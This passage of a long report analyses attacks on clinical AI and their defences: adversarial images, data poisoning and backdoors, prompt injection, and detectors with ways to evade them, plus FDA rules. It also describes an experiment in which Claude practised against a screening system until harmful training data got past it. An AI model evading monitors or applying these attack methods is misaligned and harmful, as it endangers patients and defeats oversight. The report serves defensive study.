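The counts are also a poor way to rank the products. The public documents for KIDScore D3 mention only two technologies, compared with 11 for IDx-DR, so the tool had less to look up. A manufacturer that published less would get a better score. The tool also ignores anything older than the ten latest entries, although medical equipment often runs old software. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 flaws that the language model had rejected and found no mistakes, but with a sample of that size, the model could still have wrongly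 rejected about a dozen.

The paper reports an accuracy of 95.3% for the attack outlines, as judged by two other language models. No security expert checked most of the outlines. The 95.3% is the average of the five devices' scores, so KIDScore D3's single outline counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. Counting every outline equally gives 89%, since 32 of the 36 passed.

The tool's speed may matter more than its accuracy. The researchers estimated that a person would need five and a half hours to analyze IDx-DR, and the tool took about three minutes. A manufacturer could run it every week as new flaws become public, but an attacker could too, and would need only one of the outlines to work.

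### Exposed image archives

CybelAngel's 2020 search showed that hospitals and clinics have left image archives open to the internet, so some attackers may not need to exploit a flaw in any device.

Such searches count the images that outsiders can read, without testing whether outsiders can also replace them. Some servers that let strangers download images will also accept uploads, but investigators have good reason not to check, since a test upload could end up in a real patient's record. Many exposed servers may also hold old copies that no clinical model will read. The number of exposed images is therefore a measure of poor security in general, not of how many patients' diagnoses an attacker could change.

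An image archive that outsiders can read but not change can help an attacker. It may show which patients are due for another scan, what a hospital's images normally look like and which scanner made them. The attacker would still need a way to change a file, such as the hidden device that Mirsky and colleagues placed in a hospital's network.

### Whether anyone has attacked a clinical model

As of December 2026, no confirmed attack on the inputs or training data of a clinical model in use appears to have become public. The closest events are security tests such as Mindgard's and frauds such as Charmoli's, which used genuine images and targeted an insurer.

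Incident databases are not much help in finding actual harm from clinical AI. OECD's *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* classifies the Doctronic pilot as an "AI incident" involving physical injury. The classification and the reasons given for it are AI-generated. The reasons cite doctors' concerns about what might happen but do not identify an injured patient, and according to Utah's status report, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. A researcher who counted entries in this database would count a harm that may never have occurred.

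Incident records could easily omit attacks that did occur. Hospitals and manufacturers report harm from medical devices on forms that have no question about whether somebody tampered with the input. A hospital that finds a missed tumour will probably record a software error or a radiologist's reading error and investigate no further.

A successful attack would also look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 2,000 collapsed lungs a year and its software normally misses 5% of them, or 100. Chance alone would often move that number up or down by ten. If an attacker hid three more, nobody would have a reason to investigate. To prove an attack, an investigator would need the exact file the model scored and an untouched original to compare it with. A hospital that keeps only the archive's copy would have no evidence if the attacker changed the copy sent to the model.

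Independent testing could partly make up for these gaps, but it usually requires the manufacturer's cooperation. When ophthalmology researchers approached companies about joint testing, the companies declined. They may have had ordinary commercial reasons, such as cost or fear of an unfavourable comparison. Without cooperation, outsiders are left to test substitutes, public chatbots and documents.

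The absence of public, confirmed reports is decent evidence against large-scale attacks but almost no evidence against a few careful ones. If one attack in 50 led to such a report, there would be a 55% chance of no reports after 30 attacks, and about a 1 in 24,000 chance after 500. The one-in-50 figure is only a guess, but the general pattern holds for any low rate of detection.

### Why attackers may not bother

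A simpler explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that criminals have better options. Ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers until it pays, works on almost any hospital and requires no knowledge of medicine or machine learning. The victim notices at once and has a reason to pay. To collect a ransom for quietly changing diagnoses, a criminal would have to explain the attack, prove it and then persuade the hospital that it would stop. Fraudsters also have easier methods, as the billing cases show.

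This explanation fits the public record well and is probably correct for most outside criminals today. Ransomware gangs and fraudsters repeat what has worked, and no technical attack on a clinical model is known to have made anyone money.

The argument that attackers would prefer ransomware is less convincing for people who want one particular result and don't want anyone to notice. A trial sponsor with a borderline drug gains nothing from ransomware, and neither does a clinic that needs a few extra positive scans each month. These attackers already have access to the data, and their attacks are the least likely to appear in incident records.

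The explanation also depends on what clinical AI is allowed to do. As long as a doctor approves every renewal in Utah, someone who fools the chatbot still has to fool the doctor. Once the system can send prescriptions to a pharmacy by itself, the same manipulation could get someone a drug within minutes. The fixed rules exclude the drugs with the highest street value, but Doctronic hopes to add other drugs, including injectable GLP-1s, which are expensive and in demand for weight loss.

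## Measured and proven strength of defences

A manufacturer can make the model itself harder to fool, or protect the files, training data and actions around it. Researchers have published far more numbers on the first approach than the second. Most of those numbers measure how well a defence resists attacks that existed when its inventors tested it.

### Training on attacked images

*Adversarial training* means attacking a model while it is still learning and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. The developer looks for the weights θ that solve

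min over θ of the average, over all training images, of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In the inner part, the developer uses PGD to search, as an attacker would, for the most damaging change δ to each image x. In the outer part, the developer trains the model as usual, but on the altered images.

If each input can change by at most ε, the worst possible change moves a weighted-sum model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to rely on a few strong signals instead of thousands of faint ones. Some of those faint signals were useful, so the model often becomes less accurate on unaltered images. With ten attack steps per image, adversarial training also needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

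The best recent medical result comes from Balli and colleagues, whose model rates how clearly a CT scan shows a faint object. They tried several versions of adversarial training and found that generating new attacks throughout training worked best. They tested the trained model with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error. Training reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to 7%, or to 13% when the training also covered attacks on the object's location. The model did its normal task as well as before.

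These figures may overstate how well the defence works. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so a well-tuned version should succeed against an undefended network nearly every time, but here it failed half the time. To run it, the researchers had to divide the model's single continuous score into four artificial classes, which may have weakened the attack. Scans of a plastic test object also vary much less than scans of patients, so the model had less accuracy to lose.

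The results for real chest X-rays are much worse. Pal and colleagues tested several defences on a classifier for many diseases. Its AUC was 0.80 on unaltered images, and the table gives its AUC under attack. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Defence | PGD attack | Image-generator attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Slight blurring | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| JPEG compression | 0.53 | 0.46 |
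| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The strongest defence recovered about a third of the AUC lost to PGD and a quarter of that lost to the generator. One likely reason it didn't recover more is that Pal and colleagues added images attacked in advance to the training set, instead of attacking the model again as its weights changed. A model trained this way can resist a fixed set of changes but remain vulnerable to new ones. Their comparison of defences also leaves out unaltered X-rays, so any loss of accuracy on those images is unknown.

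*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that, on photographs of skin lesions, adversarial training cut the success of evasion attacks by 58% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12% and made training take 1.8 times as long. Adding filters such as JPEG compression apparently improved both protection and accuracy, blocking 72% of attacks with a 3% loss of accuracy.

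This is weak evidence. The paper's methods section describes a tool for poisoning training data, not the evasion attacks used to produce these figures. The short training time suggests the researchers trained against a one-step attack or attacked only some of the images. The paper also gives the loss of accuracy as 3% but says the model kept 89% of its original accuracy, which would be a loss of 11%.

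Still, a loss of the size they report would matter a great deal. Suppose a hospital runs 100,000 images a year through a model, attackers alter ten of them, and every attack would otherwise succeed. If adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points and stops 58% of attacks, the hospital gets about 12,000 more wrong answers a year and prevents about six attacks. An insurer whose software approves payments might reasonably accept that loss, because many of the people who send it images would profit from a particular answer.

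### Why many published defences failed

An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack, because a strong defence has to resist future attacks as well as existing ones. It also recommends judging a defence by the best attack on each image. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, reporting them separately makes the model look 50% robust, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

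Few defences have passed this test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness. The inventors of 12 defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

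Nearly all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks on their defences, but many had reused an attack designed for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the 13 are not a random sample. None was a medical system, but the ways they failed are still relevant to medical defences.

Many defences hide the slopes that an attacker follows. One of the 13, called k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values the network keeps, so the score jumps and its slope at any one point is useless. PGD then fails, but the harmful images still exist. An attacker can find them with methods that use the model's scores at many nearby points instead of its slopes.

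JPEG compression hides slopes too, because it rounds numbers. The attacker can compress the image normally when computing the score, then treat the compression as having no effect when computing the slope. This works because the compressed image is nearly the same as the original. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the slope over many random draws. Anyone who tests a filter only against attacks that ignore it will therefore overestimate its strength, which may explain why Gerhart and Iyangar's filters seemed so effective while using so few resources.

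Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with other defences resisted attacks less well than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in adversarial training is too weak to find the harmful images, the model never learns to resist them.

They also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) repeated the advice to design them by hand. The poisoning experiment at Anthropic makes this conclusion doubtful, because Claude practised against a copy of a screening system until its harmful training data got through. The system screened text rather than classifying images, but the result suggests that a defence can no longer rely on attackers lacking skilled labour.

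### Detecting altered images

A developer can leave the model unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a simple one. The software scores each image, adds faint random noise and scores it again. Noise barely changes the score of an ordinary image, but it can disrupt the precise pattern that an attacker has added, which moves the score back towards the correct diagnosis. The detector raises an alarm if the score moves more than twice as far as it typically does for unaltered images.

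The researchers tested the detector on chest X-rays of children, MRI scans of the brain and photographs of the retina, using three networks and four standard attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the unaltered ones. It needs no retraining and only a few extra runs of the model per image.

The test favoured the detector, however. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, leaving the image barely past the decision boundary. A real attacker could continue until the model was confident of the wrong answer, as Finlayson's group did, and noise would then be less likely to reverse it. The researchers also excluded images that the model had misread before any attack. A hospital can't do this, and noise changes the model's output more when the model is uncertain about an image, so the false-alarm rate in practice would probably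 be higher than 3%.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their method, but they do not report trying. An obvious first attempt would be to average the slope over random noise. Han and colleagues' heart-tracing experiment is also evidence against the claim, since the network misread all 1,000 noisy versions of their altered tracing. Other detectors look for unusual patterns inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues got past many of these by altering an image until its internal pattern matched that of a genuine image with a different label.

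Even if nobody could evade a detector, most of its alarms could be false when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers alter one scan in 100,000, and a detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In ten million scans, it would catch 95 of the 100 altered ones and flag about 100,000 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. At the rates that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska measured, about one alarm in 3,200 would be real.

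For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, a developer would need to run about 300,000 genuine scans through the detector without a false alarm, whereas the chest X-ray test set contained 624 images.

A detector is much more useful where attacks are common. Suppose an insurer audits 1,000 images from a clinic it suspects, and 100 of them are altered. A detector that catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones would flag 95 altered images and nine genuine ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct.

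### A guarantee against small changes

*Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size alters the model's answer. The guarantee covers every attack within that size, including adaptive ones. *Randomised smoothing* is one method that works for large networks.

The developer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and uses the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. An attacker cannot alter the most common answer with any change whose length is less than

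R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The guarantee works because an attack only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the answers must stay the same. For a change of length d, the top answer's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and the runner-up's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These bounds become equal when d reaches R.

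With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. If a change of that length is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image 224 pixels square, each value changes by 0.32 / √150,528, or about 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a fifth of one grey level in an ordinary image file.

Finlayson's group allowed changes of up to 0.02 per value, which can add up to a length of 7.8, or 24 times this radius. To certify the model against such changes with the same probabilities, the developer would need σ to be about 6. The noise would be about six times the full range from black to white, and the X-ray would be unrecognisable.

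Even the smaller noise level, a σ of 0.25, could easily hide a faint lung nodule, so the model would probably miss more disease. The developer also has to estimate pA by running the model on many noisy copies. At a hundredth of a second per run, 10,000 copies take 100 seconds. Even if all 10,000 gave the same answer, the developer could be 99.9% confident only that pA is above about 0.9993. That gives a radius of about 0.80, or half a grey level per value.

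A certified answer is guaranteed to be stable but can still be wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes the "Shadow Attack", which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. The attack makes changes that exceed the certified radius but still look natural, and the altered image then receives a certificate for the wrong answer. The certificate is mathematically valid, but a hospital would be mistaken to treat it as evidence that the image was genuine.

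None of the medical defences above has a certificate. Balli, Pal, Gerhart, Malatyński and their colleagues measured resistance to particular attacks. Abtahi and colleagues recommend medical systems with "verifiable robustness guarantees", but present no such system for image attacks.

### Signatures and access control

A digital signature avoids the detector's false alarms because it doesn't depend on judging whether an image looks altered. The scanner computes a *hash*, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Before the model reads the file, the hospital's software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different hash, so the check catches an invisible perturbation as easily as a crude forgery.

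Checking digital signatures would expose scans altered by a device like the one Mirsky and colleagues hid between the scanner's workstation and the network, provided the scanner signed the scans before they reached the device. A hash without a signature is weaker because an intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash leaves no mismatch.

The main problem with signing images is that hospitals compress them, resize them and correct patients' names, and each of these changes breaks the signature. Staff could ignore the resulting warnings, which would defeat the purpose of signing. The hospital could instead sign the file again after each change, but every machine that can sign files would then be another target for an attacker. Old scanners may not be able to sign files at all.

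A signature also shows only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it, so it would not have exposed Charmoli's X-rays or an adversarial patch on a camera lens. A clinic that owns the scanner may be able to give the scanner any input.

Access control is similarly limited. Encrypting hospital traffic would have stopped Mirsky's device from reading scans and passwords, at a modest cost. Capping the number of images each account can submit would slow down black-box attacks. An attacker who needs 10,000 attempts and can make 100 a day would take more than three months. But a transfer attack may need only one submission, and a provider who submits false images to an insurer already has an account from that insurer.

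### Checking the training data and the finished model

A developer can start to defend against poisoning by recording *data provenance*, meaning who supplied each image and label and who has changed them since. If someone finds a backdoor, the developer can use these records to remove the data from the hospital that supplied the poison, then retrain the model. Provenance is less helpful for detecting poison, because a false label from a dishonest employee still has a genuine record.

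Backdoor scans look for the poison directly, and one type, called *spectral signatures*, looks for it in the training data. In the white-square example, the 300 marked X-rays have the same label as about 90,000 genuinely normal ones. The trained model processes the marked images differently, so its internal values for them tend to be shifted in the same direction. The developer finds the direction in which the internal values vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. This works best if the square is the largest source of variation, but in a collection from 50 hospitals, differences between scanners could be larger.

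The other type examines the finished model. The developer uses the model's gradients to search for the smallest patch that turns every diseased X-ray into a "normal" one, which is much faster than trying 25 million patterns. If a very small patch works, the model probably has a backdoor. But this search would not find poisoning that targets a demographic group, because that poisoning doesn't use a patch. A scan can also come too early, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. A developer therefore needs to scan the final model as well as each hospital's contribution.

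In federated learning, the central server can combine the hospitals' updates in a way that limits each one's influence. Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 5.0 to the same weight. The average is 1.12, but the median is 0.2, so the extreme update has little effect if the server uses the median. A dishonest hospital that knows this can instead send smaller changes over many rounds.

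Abtahi and colleagues match defences like these to each of their eight hypothetical attacks. For example, they recommend spectral signatures and input checks for medical imaging, and robust combination of updates for federated learning. They also propose a system called MEDLEY, which runs several models side by side, such as older versions of the same product or products from different vendors, and checks for disagreements between them.

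A single disagreement between models would be a poor sign of an attack, since the researchers estimate that even expert radiologists disagree on 3% to 5% of cases. MEDLEY would therefore monitor for patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. This might reveal an attack on that group, but probably not a backdoor used on a few patients a year. Models from different vendors may also make the same mistake because they were trained on the same poisoned public dataset.

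The researchers describe all of their MEDLEY designs as theoretical and have not assessed their cost, number of alarms or false-alarm rate. Privacy law is a further obstacle. American and European rules allow some analysis of patients' records for security, but most hospitals avoid large-scale searches for anomalies because they fear breaking them.

They also suggest restricting what a model can output. An orthodontic program called Dynasmile reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements. If poisoning made the program place a point where no face could have one, a simple check would catch it. An attacker could still aim for measurements that are wrong but anatomically possible, and many diagnoses cannot be reduced to a few measurements.

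### Checks on language models

Alber's group, which poisoned a language model with vaccine misinformation, also built a defence that checks the model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of accepted medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Software extracts the medical claims from each answer, looks for them in the graph, and flags the answer as possible misinformation if any claim has no match. The check does not depend on what caused an error, so it can catch ordinary mistakes as well as errors caused by poisoning or prompt injection.

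The method caught 91.9% of harmful passages in the group's test, and about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. That fraction would be larger in a hospital where misinformation was rarer than in the test. The graph has to be kept up to date, or correct statements about new drugs will be flagged. It contains general knowledge, not patient records, so it cannot be used to detect that a patient's recorded penicillin allergy is false or that a summary leaves out a history of drug misuse.

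A simpler defence is to add a warning to the model's instructions. Medical Economics (2025) describes a Mount Sinai study that tested six language models on 300 cases containing invented medical details. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the false details in up to 83% of cases. The warning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the health system's chief AI officer said that a single misleading phrase could still prompt a confident wrong answer.

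A much larger study led by Mount Sinai followed in 2026. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 20 models with public weights cases in which an instruction conflicted with a patient's safety. The models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Some runs included a brief reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else. The reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

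*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that social pressure in the prompt raised harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%. The reminders therefore roughly cancelled out this increase. But the inputs were adversarial only in a limited sense, because the researchers prepared the instructions in advance and there is no sign that they rewrote them to overcome the reminders. A real attacker could add a sentence claiming that a senior doctor had already verified the request.

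The study produced more than ten million answers, but from only 601 cases, of which 501 were variations on 50 templates. It is good evidence about those cases but much weaker about others an attacker might invent. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, the model gave the same type of answer every time in only 80.4% of the groups of ten runs. In some of the other groups it switched between safe and harmful choices, so an attacker whose first attempt fails may only need to ask again. According to Nordqvist, the paper states that it does not estimate the risk in systems that hospitals use.

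Limits on what the model can do, such as Doctronic's hard-coded list of permitted drugs, are more dependable than limits on what it writes. In the allergy case, a hospital could let its assistant read records and draft summaries but give it no means of changing the official allergy list. Staff would then have to enter every change to the list themselves.

Such limits do not prevent a misleading summary or stop a doctor from acting on it. Their effect also depends on the rest of the system. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* notes that most safety benchmarks test one base model in one mode of use. A hospital that changes the model, or lets an assistant act where it previously only advised, would need to repeat the tests.

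### Attacks and defences compared

The table matches each attack with its main defences. An insider here is anyone whose work gives them access to the data or equipment the defence is meant to protect, including a clinic that takes its own images.

| Attack | Defence | Measured effect | Tested adaptively? | Does it fail against an insider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to pixels | Adversarial training | Attack success cut from about 50% to 7% on a plastic test object (Balli and colleagues) | Partly, with a white-box attack | Not for the changes it covers; yes for staged or swapped images |
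| Small changes to pixels | Noise-based detector | 94.8% caught, 3.0% false alarms (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska) | No | Probably, if the insider can practise against it |
| Small changes to pixels | Randomised smoothing | Radius of 0.32 in the worked example; no medical result | Not needed inside the radius, where the proof covers every attack | Not inside the radius; yes for larger changes |
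| Altering a file after capture | Signature made by the scanner | No medical trial; strength rests on the cryptography | No | Yes, if the insider controls the scanner or the key |
| Intrusion and repeated queries | Encryption, logins and query limits | None | No | Yes |
| Poisoned data or backdoor | Provenance records, backdoor scans and MEDLEY | None; proposals only (Abtahi) | No | Often, though provenance may identify the culprit later |
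| Medical misinformation in a model's answers | Knowledge-graph check | 91.9% of harmful passages caught (Alber's group) | No | Yes, if the insider falsifies a patient's record or the graph |
| Unsafe instructions to a language model | Safety reminders | Harmful choices cut from 16.6% to 10.1% (Nordqvist) | No | Yes, if the insider can edit the model's instructions |
| Prompt injection that triggers an action | Fixed limits in ordinary code | No published rate | No; Mindgard did not reach Doctronic's renewal system | Yes, if the insider can change the code |

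## What regulators require manufacturers to show

Manufacturers mostly decide which of these defences to build and how thoroughly to test them. Regulators can limit that choice, but the documents they issue differ greatly in legal force. Manufacturers must follow the law, while guidance explains how the regulator thinks they should meet it and leaves them free to find another way. Drafts and discussion papers are not binding either, though companies often follow them in the hope of a quicker review. Most official texts that mention attacks on AI models are either non-binding or not yet in force.

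### The American law on connected devices

Congress passed section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts even a USB port that technicians use only for servicing, so almost any diagnostic AI product would qualify.

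A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
- It must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It has to patch known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle, and critical ones as soon as possible.
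- It must supply a *software bill of materials*, which is a list of every software component in the device.

Doctronic's handling of Mindgard's report showed that the first duty addresses a real problem. Failing to comply with the second duty is a prohibited act.

But the law does not mention machine learning, and its duties fit ordinary software flaws better than weaknesses in a model. A bill of materials lists programs, so it would not reveal that a hospital had contributed X-rays with false labels. A patch can often remove a coding error completely, but nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to adversarial examples. If the FDA treated adversarial examples as a known vulnerability, nearly every image model would have a vulnerability that its manufacturer could reduce but not eliminate.

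The duties apply when a manufacturer files an application, so a device that the FDA authorised before March 2023 is not subject to them until its manufacturer files for a change. The FDA can still consider the security of older devices under its general authority over safety. Congress also let the agency add requirements by regulation. The FDA could probably use that power to make manufacturers test attacks on the model itself, but it does not have to.

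### The FDA's cybersecurity guidance

The FDA issued the current version of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. It replaced a June 2025 version under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The FDA revised the text to match new quality-management rules, not in response to recent research on attacking AI.

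Much of the advice is suited to defending against a determined attacker. The FDA tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit each flaw, rather than estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, which are a poor guide. A bug that clinicians trigger only occasionally might be an acceptable safety risk, for example, but an attacker who found it could trigger it continuously.

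Manufacturers should also assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay data. Mirsky and colleagues gained this kind of control with a device they hid under a hospital floor. A manufacturer that acted on this assumption would check, before the model analyzed each scan, that it came from the scanner unaltered.

The recommended tests include feeding the device malformed files and random or distorted inputs (*fuzz testing*), scanning its code for known flaws, checking whether several small flaws become dangerous in combination, and having skilled testers try to break in (*penetration testing*). The manufacturer should report who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, how long they worked and what they found. It should repeat security testing at regular intervals after release, for example every year.

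None of these tests specifically targets the model. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file that arrives by the normal route and causes no crash. Fuzz testing would probably miss it, since random changes to an image barely change the model's score. Penetration testers could run PGD if the manufacturer included the model in scope, but the FDA does not ask for this, even though it says its security objectives apply to devices containing AI.

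The advice on updates is a larger problem. The FDA lists changes that are generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a new sterilisation method or an algorithm change that does not alter the software's architecture, structure or connections. Retraining a model on newer images could easily count as such an algorithm change. For these changes, the manufacturer can refer to its existing plan, report on any critical flaws and send an up-to-date bill of materials instead of repeating the full security documentation.

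This is sensible for most software, but a model's resistance to attack depends largely on its weights, and retraining changes them. New training data can also introduce a backdoor, or strengthen one that was too weak to notice. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, but a manufacturer that followed the list literally could skip attack tests after retraining, when they are most needed.

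Manufacturers can make some updates without a new FDA application. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the agency approves a set of future changes in advance. Such a plan could include attack tests for every retrained version, but it does not include them automatically.

When the FDA clears a device through the 510(k) route, it may also miss that the device is easy to fool, because it compares the device with an older one that may have the same weakness. The FDA can look beyond the older device when it knows of a new threat. In its own example, the agency would probably refuse to clear nursing-station alarm software that lacked the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. It could treat evasion attacks the same way, but the guidance doesn't commit it to doing so.

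### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA named the attacks in a separate draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025. Under the draft, applications for cyber devices should address data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion or stealing, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Model inversion means recovering information about the training data from the model's outputs. The last three problems often arise without an attacker, but an attacker could also cause them.

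The draft does not specify how strong an attack a model should withstand, or how often an attack may succeed. A manufacturer could run a single fast-gradient attack, report the result and claim to have addressed evasion. Such a report could be very misleading, as the weak PGD attack by Pal and colleagues showed.

Other parts of the draft would help against some attacks. The FDA recommends testing on independent data and reporting results separately by sex, age, race, hospital and brand of equipment. The separate results could expose poisoning aimed at one group of patients. The agency also recommends monitoring devices after release for corrupted inputs and changes in accuracy. But it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that use the 510(k) route, as nearly all authorised AI devices have.

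The text was still a draft in early October 2026, 21 months after publication. The FDA then made finishing it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will be guidance, so manufacturers could depart from it if they met the law in another way.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, published on 18 August 2026, is further from being a legal requirement than the draft. The web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations for applications. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

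The FDA's discussion paper proposes examining a generative device somewhat the way doctors are examined, with standard tests followed by checks in increasingly realistic settings. One of the ten test areas is whether the device stays within its permitted role. Testers would try prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually lead the model off its task, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Refusing too many legitimate requests would also count as a failure, which is a useful rule because medical documents contain many legitimate instructions.

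Testers would also check whether an agent recognises when one of its tools has gone wrong, and whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible action. The FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight but proposes no separate rules for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, testers would examine the finished product as patients or doctors would use it, not just the underlying model. This matters for products like Doctronic's that rely on fixed rules around the model. People or language models could judge the results, but they would have to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the underlying model's developer.

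Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare products. But a fixed exam tests security only against known attacks, and many published defences failed because they were tested the same way. A product that blocks 500 known injections may fail against a new one, particularly if developers have tuned it to the exam. The paper acknowledges that public benchmarks can leak into training data or become too easy. Human testers who were free to invent new attacks would provide better evidence, though their results would be harder to compare.

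The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Neither factor accounts for what an attacker might gain. A tool that approves an expensive but harmless treatment would rank fairly low on harm, but a dishonest clinic would have a strong motive to fool it.

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this, arguing that testing before launch covers only one version of a product and that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

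Monitoring works well for finding gradual changes that affect many patients, but it is likely to miss a few deliberate attacks. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of a device's outputs, and an attacker manipulates 20 of them in a year. The chance that the reviewers see at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and they would still have to recognise that it had been manipulated. If the FDA accepts the trade, it should exclude security testing from it.

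The FDA also asks how manufacturers whose devices rely on another company's model should detect changes to that model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If the supplier alters the model without notice, earlier attack tests may no longer apply. Under one proposal, the supplier could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, its training data and its updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications with the supplier's permission.

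By the close of the comment period in October, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports ranking devices by independence and potential harm. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the framework to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

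Formal policy may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came only years later. In the meantime, the agency makes policy one product at a time. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the two publications may disagree about whether a product like UpDoc counts as a regulated use of generative AI.

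### The European Union

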